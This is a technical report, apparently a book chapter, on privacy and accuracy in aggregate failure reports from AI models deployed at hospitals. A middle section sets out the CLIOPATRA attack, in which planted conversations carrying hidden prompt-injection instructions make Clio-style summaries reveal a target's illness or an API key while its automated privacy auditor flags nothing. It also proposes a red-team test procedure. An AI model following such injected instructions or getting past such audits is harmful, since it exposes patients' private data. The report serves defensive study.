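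Masking makes this review harder because a masked value looks like a random number, so the reviewer can't tell whether it contains a count or part of a patient's notes. It would be better to review the readable table first, then mask it on a connected machine that belongs to the hospital. That machine could also fetch keys and answer the coordinator, so the hospital could take part in secure aggregation while its model stayed offline. The hospital would have to be willing to put its exact counts on a connected machine. If it wasn't, it could add the full noise before export, but the pooled total would be less accurate.

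Suppose the review and transfer take two weeks. A report of a failure on the first day of a 30-day month reaches the developer about 44 days after the failure, and a report of one on the last day takes about 14. With quarterly exports, the longest wait would be about 104 days. Any correction then has to pass a review on its way back to the customer.

This delay matters less for rare failures than for common ones. At 100 allergy omissions a month across 40 hospitals, the developer needs several weeks of data to notice a change even with a live connection. But if an update caused thousands of failures a day, a developer with a live connection could see them by the next morning, while at an air-gapped hospital they might continue for weeks unless its own staff noticed.

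Late tables also create a privacy problem. If the developer publishes a total for 39 hospitals and then a corrected total for 40, the difference is the late hospital's count, plus or minus any noise. Several air-gapped hospitals could avoid this by forming their own group with a later deadline. But if the group had fewer than about ten hospitals, rare categories would often fall below the minimum.

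The noise and any minimum the hospital sets for its own counts work without a connection, because the hospital applies both before the table leaves. But no outside key service tracks how often the hospital has used the same data, so the hospital has to keep its own record of ε. If a disk is lost, staff should resend the same noisy numbers. Generating new noise would count as another release, and anyone who obtained both tables could average them to reduce the noise.

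Encryption and attestation depend more on timing. The hospital could bring in a public key with its monthly software update and encrypt the table before export, but in a system like Google's, keys expire, and a table that arrived too late would be unreadable. A signed attestation record can go on the same disk as the table, but the developer can't tell from the signature alone whether the record is new or a copy from an earlier month. To check this, the developer could include a random number in each update and require the next record to contain it. The hospital has a similar problem when it checks the developer's protected machine. If researchers find a flaw in the machine's firmware, the offline hospital may keep accepting that firmware until somebody brings in an updated list.

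## Testing whether the published aggregates leak

A report that reaches the developer safely can still reveal private facts to its readers. Written descriptions from a system like Clio have no formal privacy guarantee, so a hospital that wants to send them should first try to extract private information from its own reports.

### Who might attack, and what counts as harm

A test needs a threat model, which sets out who the attacker is, what they know and which outcomes count as harm. Anthropic published one in August 2026 for the data from its pilot with outside researchers. It covers four harms:

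- Linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, for example by showing that a named person discussed their bankruptcy.
- Learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness, even if the data never state it.
- Attributing a fact to the members of a small, recognisable group, such as a local congregation.
- Linking an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity, such as an unannounced product.

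Anthropic assumes that the attacker is an outsider who has all the published data and knows how the method works, including the prompts. The attacker can search the web, social media and public records, and can use the most capable AI models. The assumption about AI models seems reasonable, since Northeastern University (2026) reports that one of its professors, Tianshi Li, used an off-the-shelf language model to de-anonymise some of the 1,250 interview transcripts that Anthropic had released. But a whole transcript gives an attacker much more to search for than a cluster description does.

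An attack can succeed without singling out one person. Anthropic considers it minor if someone narrows a cluster about swimming to 20 real people, but much more serious if the cluster is about ending a relationship.

Anthropic also checks each release against three criteria from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data are safely anonymous if no combination of details is unique to one person, nobody can match the data to records held elsewhere, and nobody can draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. The guidelines are still a draft, and the consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

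One of the EDPB's examples shows how totals can fail the last criterion. A company publishes that it pays its engineers €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 combined. Anyone with both documents can subtract to find that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

A business customer will probably worry most about harm to the organisation. An organisation would rarely stand out among the many unrelated users in Anthropic's pilot. But a reader of a report from a self-hosted deployment may already know that it comes from one hospital, or from a list of 40. A cluster named "Plan the closure of a maternity ward" might cover 60 conversations by 30 managers, enough to pass many minimum cluster sizes. It would reveal the hospital's plan without identifying any person. Pooling data from all 40 hospitals doesn't always hide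 which one a cluster describes. If only one of them has a burns unit, any description that mentions burns dressings points to it.

The EDPB's three criteria protect individuals, so a report could meet all of them and still reveal sensitive information about the hospital. The hospital decides whether to send reports, so a developer that ignores this risk may receive none.

### Drawing out one person's illness

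In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations in its data. The planted conversations resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions for the models that process them, a technique known as prompt injection. The attacker plants one fewer than the minimum cluster size, so Clio drops the cluster if it contains only these. If the target's conversation joins them, the cluster is just large enough to publish, and its description may name the target's illness.

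The researchers used Claude to write 100 medical chats based on artificial patient records. In each run, they mixed one of these chats with 1,000 public conversations from WildChat. They then played an attacker who knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to identify the patient's previous illness from a list of 47. A language model given the same facts but no output from Clio guessed correctly 22% of the time.

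They tested Clio with four families of models, and looked for the illness in its output either with a simple text search or with a language model. If the text search found nothing, the attacker could fall back on a guess or decline to answer. The last two columns cover the version that declined:

| Models running Clio | Correct, text search or guess | Correct, using a language model | Answered without guessing | Correct when answering |
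|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The last two columns matter most because, according to the EDPB, a method can count as successful even if it works on only one person, but not if the attacker can't tell which of many guesses is right. Here the attacker could tell, since with the Claude models the attack found the illness of 17 people in 100 and gave no wrong answers.

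Claude probably did best partly because Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for it. A hospital that runs the same prompts on a small local model will probably get weaker privacy protection. The leak begins in the first summary, which still contained the illness in 49% of chats when Claude 3 Haiku wrote it and 73% when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did.

More data made the attack less effective, because the planted chats landed in the target's cluster less often. In tests where the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack could extract the illness of 26% of targets from the Claude version with 1,000 chats, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. The 2% is about two of 100 targets, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The attack was still right whenever it gave an answer.

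The researchers gave Clio's automated auditor the 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted an illness, and it rated none of them as a privacy violation. More than half received the best possible score. A stronger auditing model also flagged none. The auditor's explanations were that the descriptions contained no names and that the illnesses were common. Both points are true, but the auditor is given only the description, not what the attacker already knows about the target.

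Human reviewers might have spotted some of these descriptions because they included a patient's age, gender or symptoms. The researchers therefore built a version whose descriptions looked like ordinary requests for help with a paper. With the Claude models, it worked on 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the earlier version, and only about 15% of its descriptions contained any of those details.

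The researchers also ran a test closer to business use. The target chats asked for an app and contained a company's name and an API key, which works like a password between programs. The attacker knew the company and the type of app, and recovered the key from 56 of 100 chats. These chats were unusually easy targets because each asked for the key to appear exactly as written.

The local copy may also have been easier to attack than the real system. Going by the published algorithm, it checked how many conversations a cluster had but not how many accounts they came from. Anthropic checks both, so someone attacking the real system would also need enough accounts.

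Noise worked better than the auditor. The researchers attacked a simplified version of Urania, Google's differentially private alternative, and made the test harder by putting every possible illness on its keyword list. This table shows how often the attacker was right when giving an answer:

| Models | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
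| Llama | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

The noise sometimes puts an unrelated illness in the description, so the attacker can no longer rely on it. The formal guarantee at ε = 25 provides almost no protection, since e^25 is about 72 billion. These results therefore show only that the noise disrupted this particular attack, and a better attack might reveal more at the same ε.

### Searching for planted secrets

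Testers can also look for leaks without simulating an attacker, by putting invented secrets, called canaries, into the conversations and searching the published descriptions for them. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and gave each a 60% chance of containing a canary, such as an email address or phone number. The software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples from it.

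Canaries appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96.2%), but only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked (2.8%). The rates differ so much because a whole cluster counts as leaking if its description quotes a single conversation. A hospital should report both, since the cluster rate shows how many descriptions need fixing and the canary rate shows how likely any one secret is to leak.

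Mehta chose quotation as a bad case. Clio's prompts ask for a general description instead, so the result does not estimate how often Clio leaks.

Mehta then dropped clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern-matching to remove email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings. No canaries leaked after that, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. Mehta didn't test the two defences separately, but the conversations in the published clusters still contained 1,699 of the 1,835 canaries. The minimum size had therefore removed few of them, and the pattern-matching probably prevented most of the leaks.

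That makes the result less reassuring, because the patterns included ones that matched the canaries. Real secrets don't always have a predictable format, and Mehta acknowledges that pattern-matching would miss a description such as "the developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup on January 15th".

### The Imperial College audit and the case against planting

Before publishing the pilot's clusters, Anthropic commissioned a test from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which mainly studies systems from an attacker's point of view. It gave the lab the clusters and the threat model. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. Anthropic reports that they could not reidentify any user or find any other violation of the threat model.

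The auditors did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because its description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic does not regard this as a violation, because the link didn't point to any person, small group or organisation. It plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases, and to try the auditors' method itself on future releases. Anthropic also thinks a private tool is very unlikely to be exposed this way, because many unrelated users would have to be using it. But at a hospital, hundreds of colleagues may use the same in-house program.

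The audit is consistent with *CLIOPATRA* because the auditors worked from finished clusters, while the attack depends on adding conversations before the clusters are formed. Anthropic judged such an attack too difficult to be worth the effort. An attacker would not know what question the researchers would ask or when to plant conversations, because Anthropic publishes the sampling period only after a study. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight enough cluster and pass automated and human review.

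The researchers behind the attack disagree. They argue that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that publishing the clusters gives people a reason to try the attack. They think Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations, potentially millions. They say malicious actors already do this routinely, and cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes distillation (training one model on another's answers) among the misuse Anthropic disrupted.

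Distillation may show that people can send Claude huge numbers of messages, but this attack also requires the messages to reach a particular study. The target's own conversation has to be in the sample too, so if a study uses 1 conversation in 1,000, an attack on a single conversation will fail at least 999 times in 1,000, however many others the attacker plants. Anthropic's judgement therefore seems right for now for consumer chat at its scale, although it depends on the size of the service and not on the privacy layers.

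*Research highlight*, a blog post by Ted, a privacy consultant, describes the attack as a new version of one that has worked for decades against minimum group sizes, and faults Clio's original analysis for overlooking it. The post also concedes that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. That reason weakened in August, when Anthropic released the pilot's clusters.

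### An attack on a single hospital

A hospital has few of the advantages that protect Anthropic. Its 50,000 monthly conversations fall between the two larger sizes in the attack study, and a clinic with 1,000 would match the size at which the attack worked best. If the hospital analyses every conversation, the target's is certain to be included. With monthly reports that always use the same questions, an attacker also knows when to plant conversations and what they should resemble.

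The targets in the study stood out among WildChat's mixture of topics, but medical conversations are common at a hospital. The planted chats might therefore cluster with other patients' conversations as well as the target's, or the target's conversation might end up in a different cluster. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Outsiders usually can't log in, which gives the hospital one important protection. They could still reach the model indirectly if staff paste in letters or emails that contain hidden instructions, but planting dozens of these in one month would be hard. A hospital that offers a chatbot to patients loses much of this protection.

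Employees can easily plant conversations. The more realistic attacker is someone with an ordinary account who wants to know what a colleague asked the model about, since a system administrator who can read the logs has no need to plant anything. They may know the colleague's age, job and recent sick leave, which is more than Anthropic's outsider could be expected to find. The EDPB recommends judging anonymity separately for each party that might obtain the data, according to what else that party can access. Someone on the same ward may therefore be able to identify a colleague from data that are anonymous to the developer.

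The hospital can make this much harder by counting users instead of conversations. If each cluster needs at least 50 users, one employee can't fill a cluster alone, and extra accounts are harder to create when they are tied to staff names than on a public website. For written descriptions, the hospital could also analyse a random sample of conversations from dates it keeps secret. This would suit a search for new categories, which doesn't need every conversation.

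Fixed categories remove the risk that a description will name an illness, but planted conversations can still make the counts reveal information. Suppose the hospital publishes any category with at least 50 conversations, and an employee plants 49 about a rare condition. If the category appears in the report, somebody else must have asked about it. Differential privacy limits what the employee can learn, because its guarantee holds even if the employee wrote every conversation in the data but one.

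Combining reports over time is another risk. Anthropic doesn't consider this a useful way to attack its pilot, because each study drew a separate sample from a separate period, but says it would reconsider if it followed the same users over time. A hospital that reports on the same 1,000 users every month is following them over time.

The developer needs checking too, because it may both supply the questions and receive the answers, so it could ask about something that identifies a ward or a member of staff. A hospital could review the developer's questions and try them on public conversations first, as Anthropic did in its pilot.

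### A test before each release

The proposed procedure below combines these methods. The hospital would run steps 3 to 5 on a private copy of its data, so that invented conversations don't affect the real counts.

1. **List the readers.** Write down who will see the report, what each of them already knows and who can add conversations. Include an ordinary employee, another hospital and the developer. Decide which facts about the hospital itself must stay private.
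2. **Try to recover hidden numbers.** Have a program subtract the published counts from the totals and from earlier reports. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, which leaves one with high frustration.
3. **Plant canaries.** Use invented names and record numbers, but also secrets with no fixed format, such as "the surgeon who returned from sabbatical in March". Don't show them to whoever writes the redaction patterns. A program can search the report for exact matches, and a person should read it for paraphrases.
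4. **Remove one user.** Run the analysis with and without that user's conversations and look for conclusions about the user that are possible only with them. The EDPB describes this kind of comparison. Clusters change between runs anyway, so repeat each version several times.
5. **Plant conversations.** Invent about 100 patients and staff members, and let a tester with an ordinary account try to extract a fact about each. Compare the results with guesses made without the report. Use the hospital's own models and its real volume of data.
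6. **Give the finished report to outside readers.** Provide them with a capable AI model, and include somebody who knows the hospital well. Ask them to identify a person, a ward, an in-house program or an unpublished plan.
7. **Decide and keep a record.** Hold the report back if any tester extracts a fact and can tell that it is right. The EDPB asks organisations to document their tests and keep the documents afterwards.

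In step 5, the hospital can reuse its existing summaries, so it only has to summarise the new conversations, repeat the clustering and describe the one cluster that contains the planted chats. *CLIOPATRA* reports the same success rates with this shortcut as with the full system for all four model families.

Steps 1, 2, 6 and 7 should come before every report. A hospital that sends only noisy counts from fixed categories probably needs to repeat steps 3 to 5 only when the model, questions, minimums or noise settings change. If it sends written descriptions, it should repeat steps 3 to 5 every time, because each month's conversations produce new clusters.

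Even if the attack fails on all 100 invented people, its true success rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the hospital would need about 300 failures in a row.

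## Checking that the reports are accurate

Suppose a hospital's monthly report lists three allergy omissions. That number can be wrong for two reasons. The classifier may have mislabelled some conversations, and the hospital reported the result in good faith. Or the classifier may have found nine omissions, and somebody removed six of them, changed the software or typed in a different number. Hospital staff can find the first kind of error by reading some of the conversations. The developer can't read them, so it needs other evidence to detect either kind.

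### What the 2026 pilot found, and how far to trust it

The three research groups in Anthropic's 2026 pilot could not read the Claude conversations they studied. A Stanford lab studied how people work with Claude, an Oxford lab studied how people feel while using it, and METR studied how much time it saves programmers. Each group wrote its own questions, tried them on the public WildChat conversations and then received only aggregate results for its sample of Claude conversations from April and May. According to Anthropic (2026), its contracts limited its review to privacy, information that might help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information and the accuracy of the research.

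*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the full paper published by Stanford's group, reports that the user led the work in 72% of conversations and that something impeded the user's progress in about half. Oxford's early results link refusals and disagreement by Claude with pushback from users. METR's early results suggest that newer models save more time.

The labels behind these findings are hard to check. For each question, Shao and colleagues labelled 10 WildChat conversations by hand and compared their answers with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. At first the answers matched only 56% of the time, so the group reworded the questions until the answers matched on every conversation. This is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. Even a perfect score on 10 new conversations would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, and the group had already used these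 10 to fix the wording. The group acknowledges that it could not validate its labels on the Claude.ai data.

Testing on public conversations was also less useful than Anthropic had hoped. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories in the real runs. Anthropic's own staff usually reword a question many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

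Questions that force an answer can lead Claude to invent attitudes as well as mistakes. If researchers ask about every user's attitude to running, Claude may decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations.

Some cluster descriptions are harshly worded partly because Clio's prompt slightly favours clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps staff notice real harm but also makes minor problems look worse. Anthropic therefore advises against using cluster sizes to measure how often harm occurs.

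The accuracy figures that Tamkin and colleagues published, including the 94% for sorting artificial chats, cover only the topic of a conversation. The researchers did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, and a developer looking for failures mostly needs questions about behaviour.

### Comparing labels with conversations

A hospital has an advantage over the three research groups, because it can authorise some of its staff to read a sample. METR did this on a small scale with its own employees' programming sessions. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a spot check of 100 messages that the software had classed as typed by a person found no obvious mistakes. (With 100 messages, the true error rate could still be about 3%.)

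Reading conversations helps only if the readers agree on what they are looking for. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), Hicke and Tomlinson tested a classifier that judged whether a chatbot had completed the user's task. The two independently labelled 300 conversations and agreed with each other on only 62% of them. They concluded that the classifier was mostly detecting how concrete the task was.

A hospital could use the following procedure for a fairly common category, such as "the user had to correct the model". The sample sizes are suggestions:

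1. Choose 400 conversations at random from one month, 200 that the classifier flagged and 200 that it did not.
2. Have two members of staff separately label the same 100 of these, without seeing the classifier's answers. If they disagree on more than about 10, rewrite the definition and start again.
3. Have one of them label the other 300, then calculate how often the classifier was right in each group.
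4. Use those rates to correct the published figure.

At three minutes per reading, this takes about 25 hours. The hospital should repeat it whenever the model, classifier or question changes, and could check perhaps 50 new conversations a month in between.

Suppose the classifier flags 12% of the month's conversations. Staff confirm 160 of the 200 flagged ones (80%), and find 4 real cases among the 200 unflagged ones (2%). The corrected share is:

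0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 0.114, or 11.4%

With samples of this size, the true share probably lies between 9.5% and 13.2%. The classifier agreed with staff on 356 of the 400 conversations, or 89%, but flagged conversations make up half of the sample and only 12% of the month's conversations. Weighting flagged and unflagged conversations by their share of the month raises the agreement rate to 96%. Hicke and Tomlinson deliberately included many of the rarer labels in their sample. One researcher agreed with the classifier on 39% of that sample, and the same adjustment raises the figure to an estimated 81% for the whole collection.

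Later months need a slightly different correction, because the share of flagged conversations that are real changes when the problem becomes more or less common. Let p be the share of conversations that the classifier flags, r the share of real cases that it catches, and f the share of other conversations that it flags by mistake. The corrected share, θ, is:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

In this example, r is about 84.5% and f is about 2.7%. If the classifier flags 15% of conversations the following month, the corrected estimate of the true share is 15.0%. That estimate has risen by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 3 for the flagged share.

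This formula dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for labels from language models. The paper shows that the formula stays unbiased when the conversations that people checked have a different mix of cases from those being counted, as long as r and f stay the same. Some newer methods become biased in this situation. The paper also gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both rates. In one example, with a fairly poor classifier (r = 90%, f = 30%), about 200 human labels are enough to make the interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

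When a classifier errs mainly in one direction, its figure may still be useful as an upper or lower bound. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that their classifier also applied its label for users expressing themselves to many conversations that people had labelled as questions or tasks, so they treat that label's share as an upper bound. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, the classifier often recorded agreement with a user's beliefs as emotional support, so the reported rate of agreement is a lower bound.

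### A 1% error rate and 100 real cases

Rare failures are much harder to count. Suppose the allergy classifier catches 90% of omissions and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations. Across the 40 hospitals, with 2 million conversations and 100 omissions, it flags 90 real cases and 19,999 false ones. Only about 1 in 223 flagged conversations contains an omission. A doubling of the omissions, which was barely detectable at one false alarm per 1,000 conversations, would be indistinguishable from random variation in the number of false alarms.

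An overall agreement rate would hide the problem, because a classifier that never flagged anything would agree with staff on 99.995% of these conversations and find no omissions.

The formula still gives the right answer, but only if the hospitals know f almost exactly. The classifier flags 1.00445% of conversations, and (1.00445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) is 0.005%, or 100 cases. If each of the 40 hospitals checks 200 conversations to estimate f, the pooled estimate will have a margin of error of about 0.22 percentage points, which makes the corrected count 100 plus or minus 4,900. To narrow that to plus or minus 50, staff would have to read about 77 million conversations, more than the hospitals produce in three years.

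Pinterest has the same difficulty when it estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that has used a language model to label samples daily for more than a year. If 1 view in 1,000 breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest therefore designs its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. When the estimate rises unexpectedly, Pinterest labels the same items again and has experts check the ones that affect the estimate most before it accepts the rise as real.

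The hospitals can reduce false alarms by narrowing the search before the classifier runs. An allergy omission is possible only if the notes mention an allergy, and an ordinary program can search for that. Suppose this leaves 1 conversation in 50, or 40,000 in total. At the same 1% error rate, the classifier would produce about 400 false alarms along with the 90 real cases, though the rate may well be higher because these conversations look more like real omissions. Each hospital would get about 12 flagged conversations a month, which staff can read in under 40 minutes. The hospital can then report only the cases its staff confirm.

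Other researchers have done this kind of full review on sensitive or rare labels, and it has lowered their counts considerably. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), two researchers read every message a model had labelled as showing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent ones. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), a similar review confirmed 61 of 73 cases in which a study had explicitly prohibited the use of AI.

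Reading the flagged conversations cannot reveal the cases that the classifier missed. In the hospital example, the classifier missed 10 cases among roughly 39,500 unflagged conversations with an allergy in the notes, so staff who read 1,000 of those conversations would probably find none of the missed cases. The hospital should therefore describe its count as a minimum, especially if the count is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. In one test the model reported no failures, but without separate checks by people, that result set no upper limit on the true failure rate.

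### How a report can mislead even when the labels are right

A developer may receive accurate counts that describe only some of its customers. Suppose 10 of the 40 hospitals use an old record system and have 7 omissions each, while the other 30 have 1 each. The total is still 100. If the 10 decline to take part, the developer sees 30 omissions in 1.5 million conversations, or 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 20,000.

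METR (2026) had this problem in an experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers. A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. METR could at least ask them why. An AI developer can record which customers declined and compare their size, type and software with those of the other customers, but it still won't know the failure rates of those that declined.

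Sampling can have the same effect within one hospital. A sample drawn only from weekdays would leave out night staff and weekend discharges. The pilot had a similar limit, because METR's sample included only Claude Code users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. To prevent a hospital from choosing a favourable sample, the developer could send a random number after the month has ended, and the software could use it to select the conversations, though this wouldn't help if someone had already deleted embarrassing conversations.

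A hospital might also remove results during its review. In the pilot, Anthropic withheld or redacted clusters containing 2.96% of conversations in METR's study, 3.85% in Oxford's and 4.28% in Stanford's. (Oxford's figure excludes the question that Anthropic dropped.) These shares are small, but the clusters were not chosen at random. According to Anthropic, it shared most of the misuse that the studies found and withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. Anyone studying how users get around safeguards would therefore have lost much of the relevant data. Shao and colleagues describe the removed conversations more broadly, as ones that broke Anthropic's usage policies, so someone who read only their paper might think that most misuse was missing.

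A hospital could hide rare failures by withholding very little data. If it had three allergy omissions among 50,000 conversations, withholding 0.006% of the conversations could hide all three. Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had changed or removed, and why. A hospital's report should do the same, with a line for the number of conversations withheld and the general reason. If that number is too small to publish safely, the hospitals can pool it like any other count.

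Summarising correct results can also introduce errors. According to Anthropic's account of the pilot, over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks (those that affect other people or are hard to undo). Shao and colleagues' figure is 56%, but only of the conversations that contained a task they could assess. Since 34% of all conversations contained no such task, the share of all conversations is about 37%. Each percentage in a hospital's report should therefore come with the two numbers used to calculate it.

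Finally, the hospital could invent the counts or change the software. It might change the software without meaning to mislead anyone, for example by switching to a smaller model to save time. Users could also distort the counts. If an employee wrote 50 fake conversations with allergy omissions, the total for all the hospitals would rise from 100 to 150. Counting affected users instead of conversations would limit the increase to 1.

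### Technical checks on the report

Four kinds of check could help to detect these problems. The table shows what each could probably do in a proposed system for the 40 hospitals:

| Problem | Attested software | Range proof | Planted tests | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier mislabels conversations | No | No | Yes, for cases like the tests | Yes |
| The hospital uses a different prompt or model | Yes, if attestation covers both | No | Often | Yes |
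| The hospital leaves out real conversations | No | No | No | Only if the full logs still exist |
| Somebody changes the count afterwards | Yes, if the program signs it | Only if the new value is impossible | Sometimes | Yes |
| The hospital doesn't take part | No | No | No | No |

Attestation can show the developer which program produced a count, but the hospital still chooses what data to put into it. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the key service in Google's system does not prevent someone from submitting fabricated data. The added noise still protects real users' privacy then, but it can't make the totals accurate. The exact prompt also matters, because a small change such as "count only omissions that harmed the patient" could remove most of the cases.

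The hospital setting also reverses who has to trust whom. In Google's system, a phone checks a machine that Google operates, whereas here the developer would check a machine in the hospital's building, where somebody could physically tamper with it. Tampering is probably unlikely at an ordinary hospital, but a developer shouldn't treat the attestation as conclusive.

Since the coordinator can't read a masked count, a hospital could send −50 or 1,000,000 and spoil the total without anyone knowing which hospital was responsible. A range proof shows cryptographically that a hidden number lies between two limits, such as 0 and 10, which restricts how much a hospital can exaggerate. If five hospitals with an average of 2.5 cases each all claimed 10, the total would rise by about 38. But a range proof can't detect a false zero, and a hospital that fears lawsuits is more likely to report too few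 cases than too many. If the hospitals add up their counts in protected hardware, the program there can check the range directly, so they don't need the proofs.

The developer could check whether the classifier works at each hospital by planting test conversations, such as 20 artificial discharge summaries with missing allergies. A classifier that catches 90% of such cases should flag about 18 of them. If it flags only 5, the hospital has probably installed something incorrectly. With 20 tests, the estimated catch rate for one hospital has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Pooling all 800 tests from the 40 hospitals reduces the margin for the overall rate to about 2 points. Artificial cases are probably easier to recognise than real ones, so the catch rate on real cases may be lower.

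These tests are difficult to use against a hospital that wants to cheat. If the hospital knows which conversations are tests, it can process them correctly and still leave out the real cases. If the tests are hidden among real conversations and the counts are masked, the developer sees only the total for all the hospitals. If one hospital reported nothing, the expected number of detections would fall from 720 to 702, a drop that could also happen by chance. The tests are therefore much better at finding accidental faults than deliberate ones.

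An outside auditor with permission to see patient data could detect the most errors. The auditor should run the classifier again on a stored month, compare the total with the published one and read the flagged conversations, because a random sample of 400 conversations has only about a 2% chance of including an allergy omission. The hospital has to keep the records needed for this check. Pinterest, for example, saves the list of sampled items, the model's answers and the versions of the prompt, policy and model for every run, so that someone can later trace any published number. The hospital also has to protect these records, and an auditor can't recover conversations that the hospital deleted before the audit. The Imperial College audit of the pilot tested whether the results exposed anyone, not whether they were correct, so it isn't a precedent.

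A hospital can sometimes compare the labels with records that another system creates automatically. Anthropic did this for Claude Code without anyone reading the sessions. The automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that its classifier had labelled as creating or changing code. A hospital could similarly compare its count of discharge-summary conversations with the number of summaries filed in its record system. The numbers wouldn't match exactly, since staff write some summaries without the model, but if the gap suddenly widened, it would be worth investigating.

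These checks don't cover anyone who downloads an open-weight model, modifies it and runs it without the reporting tool. The tool is separate software, and the model runs without it. The developer doesn't know how many such copies exist or how much people use them, and can't treat a lack of reports as a sign that the model is working well. If the people who remove a model's safeguards are the least likely to install the tool, the reports will underestimate misuse, and nobody can calculate from them by how much.

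## Which safety signals survive aggregation

The rules that protect patients, staff and hospitals also remove information that the developer could use to correct its model. How much they remove depends on what the developer is looking for, because totals can easily show a common use of the model but may not show a single dangerous answer.

### Five signals under three sets of rules

The 40 hospitals could rely only on a minimum category size, such as 50 conversations. They could instead add enough noise to hide any one user, or much more to hide any one hospital. The estimates below use ε = 1 for each monthly report. They also assume that the hospitals add up their counts before applying a minimum, because separate minimums at each hospital would remove most rare failures.

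Common uses of the model survive best. If 100 users at each of 40 hospitals asked for a discharge summary last month, the total is 4,000. Noise with a standard deviation of 28 would protect each user, even one who appeared in 20 such counts, and would hardly affect that total. Hiding a whole hospital loses far more detail. Each hospital could send the share of its conversations in each category, which limits its influence much as Razeghi limits a user's. The average share across hospitals would have noise with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, enough to hide a category with 0.5% of conversations but not one with 20%.

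The rate of a known failure also survives aggregation. For example, a count of 100 allergy omissions stays useful after adding enough noise to hide any one user. If each hospital's contribution is capped at 10 cases, the count also stays useful with enough noise to hide any one hospital, unless most of the cases are at one hospital.

An update that doubles the omissions raises the monthly total by about 100. With user-level noise, the difference between two months has a standard deviation of about 17, nearly all of it from chance variation in the number of omissions. Hospital-level noise increases that to about 26, and the developer would notice the change in either case. But if ε = 1 has to cover a whole year of monthly reports, the standard deviation of the hospital-level noise in each month grows to about 170, and the developer could no longer distinguish the doubling from noise.

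Failures that nobody has defined in advance have to be found through written descriptions, which hospitals can't pool. If the only restriction is a minimum cluster size, either one hospital has to see enough similar cases by itself, or a reader has to notice something odd in a larger cluster. Differential privacy further limits detection, depending on how many users or hospitals share the failure.

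Single severe events don't survive any of these rules. A minimum size drops them, and added noise hides them. If the hospitals had a fixed category for real help with an attack, one case would appear as 1 plus noise of 1.4, which is hard to tell from 0.

| Signal | Minimum size only | User-level privacy | Customer-level privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people use the model for | Yes | Yes | Only the largest uses |
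| How often known failures occur | Yes, if the total reaches the minimum | Yes | Yes, if many hospitals have cases |
| What changes after an update | Large changes | Large changes | A doubling, but not if ε = 1 has to last a year |
| Failures nobody had defined | If one hospital has enough cases | If at least 14 or so users share them, and usually many more | If at least 14 or so hospitals share them |
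| Single severe events | No | No | No |

### How rare a pattern can be

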